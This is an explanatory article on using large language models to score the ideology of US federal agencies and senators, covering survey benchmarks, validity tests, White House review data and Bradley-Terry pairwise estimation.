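# How language models place government agencies and other public institutions on the political spectrum, and what those placements measure

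## What it means for a language model to call an agency liberal or conservative

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to a question. Since 2023, political scientists have used these models to place politicians, parties and public institutions on a scale from left to right. In *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, Wu (2025) took a list of 123 US federal agencies and asked a model, for every pair, "Which agency is perceived to be more liberal". One such pair is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes and enforces rules against pollution, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. Wu turned the answers into one number per agency, the Agency Ideology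 Pairwise Scores. Whether a score describes the agency itself depends on what produced the answers.

Wu offers the scores as a substitute for surveys of experts. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative of the Trump administration, coordinated mass layoffs across the federal government, and scholars wanted to know whether agencies with a liberal reputation were affected most. To find out, they needed to know each agency's reputation before the layoffs. Experts surveyed afterwards already know which agencies lost staff, which can affect their answers. The layoffs cannot affect the scores from a model whose training ended before they began. But when scholars use a model's scores to explain a government's actions, any error in the scores becomes part of the explanation.

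People outside universities also ask these systems political questions. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center. About half use chatbots, roughly four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% get news from them; six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million conversations between people and chatbots, mostly requests for information or for help with a text. The conversations came from public collections, which are not a random sample of users. A researcher can compare thousands of answers before trusting any of them, but someone who asks once about one agency can't tell how consistently the model would give the same answer.

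### Four things the answer could reflect

A model's label might reflect the agency's conduct, such as the rules it writes and the cases it brings. Political scientists often infer a politician's position from votes, but agencies seldom vote, and their actions are hard to interpret. Richardson, Clinton and Lewis point out in *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* that an agency's policy proposal is a strategic reaction to the incentives it faces. Staff who would like a strict rule may propose a mild one because they expect Congress to block anything stronger. An agency's origins are also a poor guide to its ideology. Richard Nixon, a Republican president, proposed and established the EPA.

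Wu's wording, "is perceived", refers instead to the agency's perceived ideology, which is where a stated group of people believe its policy views lie, whether or not they are right. Richardson and colleagues argue that if everyone in Washington believes an agency is liberal and acts accordingly, the belief helps to explain what happens to the agency. Their 2014 survey recorded the beliefs of senior federal executives, but voters or reporters who cover the White House might place the same agencies differently. Wu does not specify a group in the question, so it is unclear whose perception an answer would describe.

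A model's placements also depend on the text it learned from. Journalists, officials and campaigners have written much more about the EPA and ICE than about the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Wu warns that a model may systematically misplace agencies that rarely appear in its training text. Human experts have a similar problem. Richardson and colleagues note that a person with no experience of the Board may rate it conservative because its name includes the word "defense". A model could make the same guess. The training text may also include the survey scores that researchers later use to check the model. A model contaminated in this way could reproduce the published scores without drawing on anything else written about the agencies.

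A placement may also reflect the model's own lean, meaning the political direction of its answers when someone asks for its views on issues such as abortion or taxes. This lean differs from the attributed position, which is where the model's answers place an institution on a political scale. If the lean shifted every agency the same distance to the right, their ranking would not change. An uneven shift could distort the ranking, for instance if a model with a liberal lean tended to describe the agencies whose work its answers favour as neutral and to use political labels only for the others.

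The EPA and ICE are a poor test of which of these explains a model's placements. Pollution control is a liberal cause in present-day American politics and deportation is a conservative one, so the agencies' conduct, reputation and press coverage all suggest the same placements, and only a model with a very unusual lean would give different ones. Agencies whose reputation no longer matches their conduct, or that few people have written about, are much more informative.

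### How a model comes to have an answer

A language model can learn to associate the EPA with one political side from its training text, without anyone entering a political score for the agency. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes pre-training as the stage in which developers give a model large amounts of data, from which it learns patterns. For a language model, pre-training consists mostly of predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. After each attempt, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. If writers tend to mention the EPA alongside environmental campaigners and Democratic politicians, the parameters come to reflect that association.

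Training text conveys the order of political positions better than the distances between them. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, observe that writers describe a party as more welfare-oriented than its rivals far more often than they give its manifesto a numerical score. The same is presumably true of agencies, which is one argument for pairwise comparison, asking the model which of two items has more of a quality and repeating this over many pairs. The alternative, direct scoring, requires the model to produce a number on a scale that its training text may never have used.

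After pre-training, a model continues text, and it might well follow Wu's question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with suitable replies, a step called instruction tuning, and on feedback about which replies are better. All three of the models Wu used had gone through instruction tuning. This later training matters a good deal for political questions because it can teach a model to hedge, to decline, or to reply that federal agencies are officially nonpartisan. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains in capability increasingly come from work done after pre-training and from letting models generate intermediate steps before the final answer. A model that generates such steps may write out several considerations about the EPA and ICE before it names one of them, and its choice will depend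 partly on what it happened to write.

Chance enters because the model does not hold one fixed reply. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that at T = 1 only two continuations have any real chance, "EPA" with probability 0.8 and "ICE" with 0.2. At T = 0.5 the probability of "EPA" rises to about 0.94, and at T = 2 it falls to about 0.67. By convention, at T = 0 the program always takes the most probable token. At T = 1, one reply in five would name ICE even though the model and the question stayed the same, so researchers ask more than once. For the comparisons, Wu kept each model's default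 temperature and gave it every pair three times. Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. Attia and Chudziak had to run Anthropic's Claude Sonnet at its default because the newer versions no longer support the setting.

A model's training text also ends at a knowledge cutoff, and the model has little or no information about later events unless the developer connects it to a search engine. The cutoff is less definite than a single date suggests. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models with 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the point at which the answers got worse. OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024 for its model gpt-oss-120b, but the model gives September 2021 when asked, and its answers got worse for events from September 2023 onward. *Dated Data* (2024) adds that the effective cutoff can differ between sources within the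 same training text, so a model might draw on fairly recent news and a much older copy of Wikipedia. The reputation a model has learned for an agency therefore does not date from one particular day.

Wu needs only an upper limit on how recent a model's training data could be, and the release date of an open-weight model provides one. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters and run the same version years later, and those parameters cannot contain news from after their release. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, one of Wu's three models, in December 2024, two months before the layoffs began, and states a cutoff of December 2023. A hosted model stays on the company's computers, and the company can alter or withdraw it. Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date a less reliable limit for hosted models. Wu objected to an earlier ranking of agencies because it relied on an unknown version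 of GPT-4 that may no longer be available to anyone who wants to repeat the work.

### One scale for whole organisations

Calling an agency "liberal" treats an organisation of thousands of people as if it held a single political view. Scholars do this partly for convenience, because a single number per agency can go into a statistical model next to budget and staff size. Richardson and colleagues also give a substantive reason, which is that the liberal-conservative dimension organises how political actors think about a wide range of policy issues, so a senator who has never read an environmental regulation can still guess whether an agency is likely to be an ally.

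It is less clear what the number summarises. A legislature decides by majority, so its median member can reasonably represent the whole, but agencies have no such rule. The average employee does not set policy, political appointees come and go with each president while career staff remain, and employees who agree about their agency's field may disagree on other issues. Richardson and colleagues conclude that without a clear theory of how individual beliefs add up, nobody can tell whether an estimate captures an agency's "true" ideology. They present their own estimates as a measure of what elites perceive.

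The middle of the scale is particularly ambiguous. An agency may land there because its policies are moderate, because it shifts left or right with each administration, or because its work has little to do with left and right. The 2014 survey let executives answer "neither" or "don't know". Asking which of two agencies is more liberal assumes that both belong on the scale, although Wu did accept ties. The scale also does not capture other attributes, such as an agency's independence from the president and the skill of its workforce.

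### What a measure has to pass

Social scientists distinguish random error, which reduces a measure's reliability, from systematic error, which reduces its validity (*Neither Valid nor Reliable*, 2025). A thermometer that shows a different temperature every minute in a still room has random error and is useless. One that always shows the same wrong temperature has systematic error, and may be worse because it looks dependable.

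A measurement is reliable if it gives the same answer again when the thing measured has not changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a bigger change than anyone's teaching could undergo in that time. This test is easy for a language model to pass. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between answers, and averaging many answers removes much of the rest, but neither corrects an error that every answer shares. A harder test checks whether the answer stays the same when the order of the two agencies is swapped or the question is reworded.

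Convergent validity is agreement with established measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that a new measure is suspect if it differs from the old one and probably unnecessary if it matches exactly. They also warn that agreement can give a "false sense of security" when the older measure is poorly validated. Two scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend may agree because both count arrests, which are not the same as crimes. Likewise, human experts and a language model will agree about the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board if both guess from the word "defense". Contamination, in which the model's training data includes the established scores, produces agreement even more directly.

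A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something it should. For example, height should help predict weight, because taller people generally weigh more. Similarly, an agency's score should have some relation to how presidents of either party treat the agency. Jacobs and Wallach class predictive validity mainly as evidence that a measure is useful, and much less as evidence of what it means.

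Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach use the term more broadly, treating convergent and predictive validity as two aspects of it, and insist that it is always a matter of degree. It is still useful to separate the narrower sense from those two aspects, because a score can be reliable, agree with older measures and forecast events while measuring something other than what it is named for. If a model's answers depended entirely on how often Democratic politicians praise each agency in print, they would be reliable. They would probably agree with an expert survey, since Democrats tend to praise agencies that experts consider liberal, and they might forecast cuts under a Republican president, who has reason to target agencies his opponents admire. But a scholar who used the scores to show that the president had punished agencies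 for their policy views would be wrong about the cause.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, point out that a model can give texts nearly identical scores on every run and still measure the wrong feature each time. The risk is greater when nobody has defined the concept, and Wu's question does not define "liberal". Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, argue that human coders at least share some training and can discuss what a term means, whereas a model's reading of an undefined term is "an opaque aggregation of patterns in training data". The usual check, comparing the model's output with an existing standard, doesn't help much here. Of the 27 journal articles that Desai and colleagues reviewed, 22 made that comparison, and few looked for any other kind of evidence.

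Other evidence could help separate the rival explanations, because they predict different results. If the wording drives the scores, dropping "perceived" from the question should change them. If the model has memorised a published list, it should do noticeably worse on agencies missing from that list. If the model's own lean is responsible, models with different leans should disagree, most of all about the agencies the two parties fight over.

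## How people have measured the ideology of US agencies

No record of an agency's true political position exists, so researchers check a language model's placements against what people believe about the agencies. For the US government, the fullest source is the Survey on the Future of Government Service, a 2014 survey of senior officials. Its organisers contacted all political appointees, all career members of the Senior Executive Service (the top rank of the civil service) and other high-level managers. Richardson and colleagues received replies from 3,551 of the 14,698 people contacted (24%).

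Executives in the survey judged whether the policy views an agency holds "due to law, practice, culture, or tradition" slant liberal, slant conservative or do neither consistently, regardless of which party holds the presidency. They rated each agency from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative) or chose "don't know". The question is therefore about an agency's lasting reputation. An agency whose policies change with every new president has no consistent slant, and the ratings can't show how much its policies change.

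Richardson, Clinton and Lewis (2018), in *Appendix. Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill*, report that each executive who responded online rated at most eight agencies. Everyone was shown the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the civil service. Each executive also saw up to three agencies they worked with most and several chosen at random. Only OMB and OPM employees could rate their own agency. The researchers kept raters who had judged at least three agencies, and agencies with at least five ratings. This left 8,474 ratings of 165 agencies by 1,572 people, out of about 259,000 possible ratings. OMB and OPM account for 2,445 of them, so the other agencies have 37 each on average, and some have far fewer.

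### From ratings to scores

A plain average would mislead, because one executive's 2 may mean the same as another's 3. Richardson and colleagues therefore estimate the agencies' positions and the raters' habits at the same time:

y_ij ~ N(α_j + β_j x_i, σ_i²)

Here y_ij is the rating that executive j gave agency i, and x_i is the agency's position, which the researchers want to estimate. N is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centered on the expected rating α_j + β_j x_i. α_j is the rating executive j would give an agency at position zero, and it is high for someone who rates most agencies as rather conservative. β_j is how much that executive's rating changes when the agency's position changes by one unit, and it is small for someone who rarely leaves the middle of the scale. σ_i² is the variance of agency i's ratings around their expected values, which is larger for agencies that executives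 disagree about more.

If one executive has α = 3 and β = 1, and another has α = 3.5 and β = 0.5, the model predicts that they will rate an agency at −1.5 as 1.5 and 2.75, respectively. The ratings differ even though both executives see the agency in the same place. OMB and OPM help to show these differences in how raters use the scale, because 1,093 of the raters judged both agencies.

The researchers also gave more weight to executives who work with an agency, because they should know it better. Their method is Bayesian, so it starts from a provisional estimate and revises it as data come in. The provisional estimate for each agency is the average rating from the people who named it among the agencies they worked with most. The researchers then include those ratings again with everyone else's, so in effect they count twice. For agencies with fewer than five such raters, the researchers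 made the provisional estimate so vague that it has almost no influence.

This weighting mostly made the estimates more precise and changed the scores very little. The scores with and without it have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

An error that most raters share, such as guessing from the word "defense" in an agency's name, is a more serious problem because no term in the formula corrects for it. Richardson and colleagues surveyed executives partly to avoid such errors, but executives also rated agencies they seldom dealt with. Only 2 of the 21 raters of the Mine Safety and Health Administration worked with it often, and none of the nine who rated the Defense Commissary Agency did. The commissary agency, which runs grocery stores for military families, scored 0.34, far below the Department of Defense at 1.88, so its raters evidently did not go by the word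 "defense" alone. The Defense Contract Audit Agency scored 1.27 with 3 informed raters out of 17, and it is hard to say whether that score reflects knowledge of its auditors or a guess from its name.

### What the scores look like

The resulting executive survey scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the 165 agencies. Negative scores indicate more liberal agencies. The scores below are a selection from Richardson and colleagues. If the model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the agency's position.

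| Agency | Score | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Ratings | From executives who work with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | −1.94 | 0.24 | −2.42 to −1.45 | 31 | 17 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | −1.51 | 0.13 | −1.78 to −1.25 | 113 | 85 |
| Citizenship and Immigration Services | −0.04 | 0.35 | −0.74 to 0.64 | 21 | 12 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.28 | 1,298 | 283 |
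| Energy Information Administration | 1.33 | 0.78 | −0.43 to 2.55 | 8 | 3 |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | 1.55 | 0.15 | 1.26 to 1.84 | 65 | 54 |
| Department of Defense | 1.88 | 0.10 | 1.69 to 2.08 | 234 | 208 |

The Energy Information Administration publishes statistics about energy, yet its score is close to that of the Central Intelligence Agency (1.54). Two other statistical agencies, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (−0.30) and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (0.21), are near the middle. The Energy Information Administration may well belong there too, since its score is based on eight ratings and has a wide interval. A language model that placed it at the centre would score worse against the survey, even though that placement might be correct.

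Zero is the average of the agencies on the list, so a positive score doesn't make an agency conservative by the standards of elected politicians. To place agencies on a scale centred on politicians, the researchers asked executives how they would have voted on bills before Congress and fitted a line through the results for 70 agencies: position = −0.40 + 0.14 × score. This puts the Department of Defense at about −0.14, well to the left of Republicans in Congress, and the Department of Health and Human Services at about −0.62. But the conversion assumes that career staff's opinions on congressional votes capture everything that matters about an agency's policy views, and the line leaves over a third of the variation unexplained.

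Scores for whole departments can hide large differences between the offices within them. In the State Department, the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, which protects embassies and staff, scored 1.05, while the office for civilian security, democracy and human rights scored −1.49. A model that had learned only the State Department's general reputation (−0.72) would misplace both offices.

Agencies with many "don't know" answers tend to get moderate scores. More than 60% of the answers about the National Archives, the Federal Election Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) were "don't know", and all three score near the middle. Views on how to store government records probably have little to do with ideology, but views on campaign finance certainly do. Richardson later measured partisan conflict directly by asking 1,195 civil servants how often and how intensely the parties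 disagree about what 93 agencies should do. He reports in *How US federal agencies' political agendas could change in 2025*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, that Citizenship and Immigration Services is near the centre of the ideology scale but faces some of the fiercest disagreement in government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose work includes keeping official civilian time, is also near the centre but faces hardly any disagreement.

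### Other surveys and political donations

The executive survey scores had several predecessors. Clinton and Lewis (2007), in *Expert Opinion, Agency Characteristics, and Agency Preferences*, scored 82 agencies by combining outside experts' judgements with facts about the agencies. These are usually called the 2008 scores, after the year of the printed article. According to the *Codebook for the Clinton-Lewis PA data* (2018), the researchers wrote to 37 people in 2006, 30 of them political scientists, and 23 replied. Ho (2010), in *Measuring Agency Preferences*, puts the number of experts at 26. The experts could rate each agency as slanting liberal, slanting conservative or neither consistently, or they could answer "don't know".

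The executive survey scores correlate at 0.88 with these expert scores, which is strong agreement between two quite different panels surveyed eight years apart. But the two questions were nearly the same, and Clinton and Lewis worked on both studies. Both panels could also share the same misconceptions about obscure agencies. The agreement is good evidence that agencies have a common reputation among people who follow the federal government closely, but weaker evidence that the reputation is accurate.

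Another approach measures the political views of agency executives instead of their agencies' reputations. For *Separated Powers in the United States*, Clinton, Bertelli and colleagues asked 7,448 federal executives in 2007 and 2008 how they would have voted on 14 measures that Congress had voted on in 2006. A third replied. From the answers, the researchers estimated each person's position on a political scale, called an ideal point, using the same scale for members of Congress and President George W. Bush. They then averaged the executives' ideal points by agency. To avoid strategic answers, they left out issues tied to the agencies' own work. The result therefore describes the general politics of an agency's managers, who might hold conservative views on taxes while enforcing environmental law enthusiastically.

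The result also depends on the method of averaging. In a second version, Clinton and colleagues weighted political appointees and career staff by how much influence executives said each group had over policy. Under a Republican president, this moved the agencies' scores to the right, and the two versions correlated at only about 0.70, though they came from the same answers. The executive survey scores correlate at 0.80 with the first version and at 0.75 with the average ideology that career executives report for themselves.

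The weakest match, at 0.48, is with scores that Chen and Johnson published in 2015, based on the political donations of agency staff. *The Political Control of U.S. Federal Agencies and Bureaucratic Political Behavior*, a research proposal for this kind of measure, describes tracking federal employees' campaign contributions from 1979 onwards. The advantage of such a measure is that its estimates can change over time. Richardson and colleagues do not settle why the match is so poor. Donations may be a bad guide to a person's ideology, or adding up individuals may be a bad way to describe an agency. Donors are also seldom typical of their colleagues, which probably contributes to the poor match.

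Richardson and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that executives' perceptions are widely shared and partly reflect the views of agency staff, but they present the scores only as a measure of perceptions.

### Comparing expert ratings with votes

Ho could test expert opinion more rigorously because the FCC, which regulates broadcasting and telephone companies, is run by commissioners who vote. He had a record of 94,693 votes cast by 46 commissioners between 1965 and 2006. He asked specialists in communications policy to rate the same commissioners from very liberal to very conservative, and received 78 responses.

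The ratings and the votes broadly agreed, but experts rated Republican chairs as more conservative than their voting records suggested. They rated Mark Fowler, who chaired the commission under Ronald Reagan, as the second most conservative commissioner, though his votes were fairly moderate. The experts may have been right, since a chair influences which questions come to a vote. They may also have held the chair responsible for whatever the commission did. Charlotte Reid had the second most conservative voting record, yet experts generally called her a moderate. Ho suggests that she was little known because she was often absent and had limited interest in the commission's work. People can rate officials and agencies as more moderate when they know little about them.

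Some raters were unreliable in simpler ways. Five appear to have read the scale backwards. Another rated most commissioners sensibly but marked Harold Furchtgott-Roth, one of the most conservative, as "very liberal". Ho thinks this was probably an attempt to make him look less extreme. A statistical model can detect such cases if they are few, but it can't resolve the complaint of several experts that "liberal" and "conservative" hardly fit the commission's work. One expert would have found it easier to place commissioners between "antiregulatory" and "interventionist".

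### Inferring ideology from White House reviews

Most agencies have no comparable voting record, but they write regulations, and the White House decides which ones to review. In *Ideal Point Estimation in Political Hierarchies*, Acs (2020) proposed using these decisions to estimate agencies' ideological positions. A later version of the model, summarised by PoliSciData, estimates ideal points for 69 regulatory units from Bill Clinton's presidency through Donald Trump's first term. The units range from whole departments to single offices, such as the EPA's Office of Air.

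The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, carries out the inspections. Agencies list their planned rules in a public catalogue and mark which ones are "significant". OIRA is supposed to review the significant ones, but the definition is loose, so in practice it can skip some of them and review others that the agency marked as minor. Reviews take time, and before a review the president's staff know much more about the agency's reputation than about what the rule will say. An agency that disagrees with the president is more tempted to write the rule it wants and hope that OIRA doesn't review it. The president's staff therefore have reason to review that agency's rules more often, and Acs infers from frequent reviews that the agency and the president are far apart ideologically.

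In the later model, the probability that OIRA reviews a rule is

Φ(α_a + γ_S + η_S (X_p − X_a,t)²)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. The term α_a allows for agencies that every president reviews often, perhaps because their rules are poorly drafted. The subscript S records whether the agency marked the rule as significant. γ_S is the direct effect of that label, and η_S sets how strongly political distance matters for rules with and without it. That distance is between the president's position, X_p, and the agency's position under that president, X_a,t. Acs took the presidents' positions from an established scale based on votes in Congress and the presidents' public stands on them, with Barack Obama at −0.36 and Trump at 0.40. If Obama's and Trump's staff review an agency at the same rate, α_a accounts for that rate and the agency's estimated position is near the centre.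 If Republican presidents review the agency much more than Democratic ones, its estimated position moves to the left.

The model gives each agency a separate position under each president, so it can detect changes that the executive survey was designed to ignore. Under Trump, the EPA's Office of Air moved sharply to the right. Trump had chosen Scott Pruitt, a former Oklahoma attorney general who had fought federal climate rules for years, to run the EPA. OIRA then reviewed the agency's plans less, presumably because the White House trusted him. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that usually favours deregulation, opposed the office's rules under Obama and supported them under Trump, which fits the estimated shift.

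These ideal points barely correlate with the executive survey scores. Acs could pair 61 of the 69 units with agencies in the survey, and the correlation was 0.11. Leaving out four outliers raises it to 0.42, but a comparison should include agencies that the two methods place very differently. Agreement is better for whole departments. Acs's estimates and four other studies all put the EPA and the departments of Labor and Health and Human Services in the liberal half, and Defense and Homeland Security in the conservative half.

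The Department of Veterans Affairs is the clearest outlier. Executives gave it 0.67, to the right of most agencies, probably because of its ties to the military. But it mainly provides government health care, a liberal cause in American politics, and Republican presidents review its rules more aggressively than Democratic ones do, so Acs's model places it on the left. Other differences have more to do with the method. The Department of Education scored −1.44 in the survey but looks moderate in Acs's estimates, partly because it long made controversial policy through informal guidance to schools, which the data don't include because it isn't a formal rule. The National Park Service scored −1.37, but Acs's model places it near the centre, as it does any agency whose rules give Republican and Democratic presidents little reason to treat it differently.

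Acs's measure is based on decisions by White House staff rather than answers to a questionnaire. Those decisions rest partly on what the staff believe about an agency, so the measure is not a direct record of the agency's own conduct.

### What a language model can be checked against

A comparison with the executive survey scores can therefore show, at most, that a model reproduces what senior federal officials believed about agencies in 2014. A correlation near 0.88 would mean that the model agrees with the executives about as well as a panel of outside experts did. There is little reason to require a higher correlation, and a much higher one might mean that the model learned the scores from its training data, since all 165 are available online.

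The date of the survey also matters. When Trump, as president, claimed that the FBI's reputation was in tatters, one of the survey's organisers responded in Good Authority's *President Trump claims the FBI is tainted and its reputation in tatters* with the 2014 ratings. Those ratings show that executives saw the FBI as conservative before the dispute, but not what anyone thought of it afterwards. Text written since then, which newer models are trained on, includes a great deal about that dispute. If such a model placed the FBI further left than the executives did, the model might be wrong, or the bureau's reputation might have changed.

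The agencies on which the human measures disagree are more informative than the overall correlation. A model that places Veterans Affairs on the right matches the executives' perception, whether it learned this from general writing about the department or from the published scores. If a model places the department on the left, it would score worse against the survey but be closer to how presidents have treated the department's rules.

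## US senators compared two at a time: the method and its first test

Political scientists first tried pairwise comparison by a language model on US senators, whose recorded votes are a more reliable benchmark than anything available for agencies. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 compare senators of the 116th Congress, which sat from January 2019 to January 2021. The model's training text ended in September 2021, and the researchers avoided earlier Congresses so that later news about a senator would not affect the answers. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT-3.5, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate current models are. The procedure is still in use, and Wu later applied it to federal agencies.

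Two seats changed hands during the term, so the list has 102 senators and 5,151 possible pairs. For most pairs, the prompt began "Based on past voting records and statements, which senator is more liberal", followed by each senator's name, party and state. When both senators were Republicans, the researchers asked which was more conservative, because ChatGPT often replied that neither of two conservative Republicans was "more liberal". For pairs from different parties, the choice of word hardly mattered, since the two wordings produced scores that correlated at 0.997.

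ChatGPT usually replied with a few paragraphs. When asked about two Democrats, Ed Markey and Cory Booker, it described Markey as more liberal, mentioned his work on the Green New Deal, and added that political stances can change. The researchers gave each reply back to ChatGPT with a second prompt that asked only for the name, or for "Tie" if the reply favoured neither senator. They read a sample and found occasional mistakes, but no pattern in them. They asked about every pair three times, making 15,453 comparisons in all, and counted a "win" for whichever senator ChatGPT judged more conservative. They then used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for pairwise comparisons, to turn the wins into one score per senator.

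### What the senators' scores agreed with

The main benchmark was DW-NOMINATE, the standard scale of legislators' ideology, which places members of Congress close together if they tend to vote the same way. ChatGPT's scores correlated with it at 0.967 across all senators, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. The prompt included each senator's party, and Congress votes so strictly along party lines that a scale based on party alone would also correlate well across all senators. The correlations within each party are therefore a better test of what the model had learned about individuals, and a better guide to what to expect for agencies, which have no party label.

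Wu and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's scores with two measures based on how other people see senators. One came from a survey in which 1,110 political activists compared senators in pairs, and the other from patterns in campaign donations. ChatGPT's scores correlated at 0.941 with the activists' scores and 0.933 with the donation scores. Because these two measures and the senators' voting scores overlap a good deal, the researchers also calculated ChatGPT's correlation with each of the three while holding the other two constant. The correlations were then 0.62 for the activists' perceptions, 0.44 for votes and 0.30 for donations. The prompt had asked about voting records and statements, yet the answers followed perceived ideology most closely. A model may therefore answer from a senator's reputation even when the question doesn't ask about perceived ideology.

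On average, a senator's rank differed by about eight places between ChatGPT's scores and DW-NOMINATE. Some of the differences favour ChatGPT, as with Bernie Sanders. He sometimes votes against the Democrats because a bill is not left-wing enough for him, which moves him towards the centre of DW-NOMINATE. ChatGPT ranked him the most liberal senator, and the activists also put him at that end. Chuck Grassley was the 48th most conservative senator by his votes and the 8th by ChatGPT's answers, while Mitch McConnell was 38th by his votes and 2nd by ChatGPT's answers. Nine of the ten largest differences concerned Republicans, and Wu and colleagues attribute them to the senators' public stances towards Donald Trump and his nominees. These differences are harder to judge because the prompt did not define "conservative", and whether supporting a president makes a senator more conservative depends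 on the definition.

These differences show that ChatGPT was not simply reciting DW-NOMINATE. It could have done so in part, because its training text contained material about the published measures and it could define them correctly when asked. The researchers got better evidence from a scale with no published version. They asked ChatGPT which of two senators was more likely to support gun control, which most Congresses hold no votes on. The answers put Mark Kelly, whose wife Gabby Giffords survived an assassination attempt, among the strongest supporters. Sanders, whose home state has a strong hunting tradition, ranked in the middle of the Democrats. Pat Toomey, who had backed background checks, ranked as the most supportive Republican.

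In 2022, 15 Republican senators voted for a gun control law, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act. The gun control scores helped to predict which Republicans voted for it, even after the researchers took DW-NOMINATE into account. The model can't have memorised the vote, which took place after its training text ended, but the estimate is imprecise because the analysis included only 45 Republicans. A third scale, on abortion, placed the Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, who describe themselves as pro-choice, among the Democrats.

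### From answers to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive number α, its strength. Here strength means conservatism, since the more conservative senator wins. The model assumes that the odds of i beating j equal the ratio of their strengths:

P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) = α_i / α_j

The two probabilities add up to 1, so P(i beats j) = α_i / (α_i + α_j). Ratios are awkward to read as positions on a line. If λ_i is the natural logarithm of α_i, taking logarithms of both sides turns the ratio into a difference:

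ln [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = λ_i − λ_j

The λs are the scores. Suppose A beats B in 8 comparisons out of 10, and B beats C in 8 out of 10. The odds are 4 to 1 each time, so each gap in scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap between A and C is about 2.77, which corresponds to odds of 16 to 1. The model therefore predicts that A will beat C 16 times in 17, even if nobody has compared the two.

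If someone does compare A and C, and A wins only 8 times out of 10, no set of scores fits all three results exactly. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable. In this example, both gaps shrink from 1.39 to about 0.97. A's predicted wins are then 7.25 against B and 8.75 against C, which add up to the 16 it actually won. Maximum-likelihood scores always make each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. So when a researcher compares every pair equally often, the order of the scores is the same as the order of total wins.

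The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change its results. Software therefore sets one item's score to zero as a reference. Wu and colleagues used Murkowski, then rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1, so the choice of reference doesn't affect the final scores.

The basic model doesn't allow ties, so the researchers counted each tie as half a win for both senators. If A beats B six times, loses twice and ties twice, the record becomes 7 to 3 and the gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85. Leaving out the ties would give ln 3, or 1.10. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which counting ties as half-wins gave scores very similar to those from models that treat ties explicitly. But "Tie" covered both pairs of senators that ChatGPT described as equally liberal and pairs it couldn't assess. An item that a language model has no information about could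 tie with nearly everything and end up near the middle, as agencies with many "don't know" answers did in the survey of federal executives.

### Where the distances come from

Maximum likelihood cannot give a finite score to an item that wins every comparison. If A beats B three times out of three, the probability of that result is 0.68 with a gap of 2 between their scores, 0.95 with a gap of 4, and 0.99 with a gap of 6. A larger gap always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite. The same can happen to whole groups. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) states that scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If ChatGPT had named the Republican as more conservative in every comparison with a Democrat, the estimated gap between the parties would have been infinite.

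Software does not always warn the user about this. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted the model to the first weeks of a basketball season in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The program reported a score of −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97, when both should have been infinite, and it gave no error message. A standard test based on these numbers found no evidence that the 76ers were worse than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

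Wu and colleagues avoided the problem with bias-reduced estimation, a method David Firth published in 1993. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) explains that it is equivalent to adding a small fraction of a comparison to each pair and splitting it evenly between the two items. If there are only two items, each gains half a win, so a record of 3 to 0 becomes 3.5 to 0.5 and the gap between their scores is ln 7, or 1.95. Kosmidis and Firth proved that such scores are always finite and that the method pulls the predicted probabilities towards even odds. The correction makes little difference when both sides have many wins, but a large one when one side always wins, because without it the gap would be infinite.

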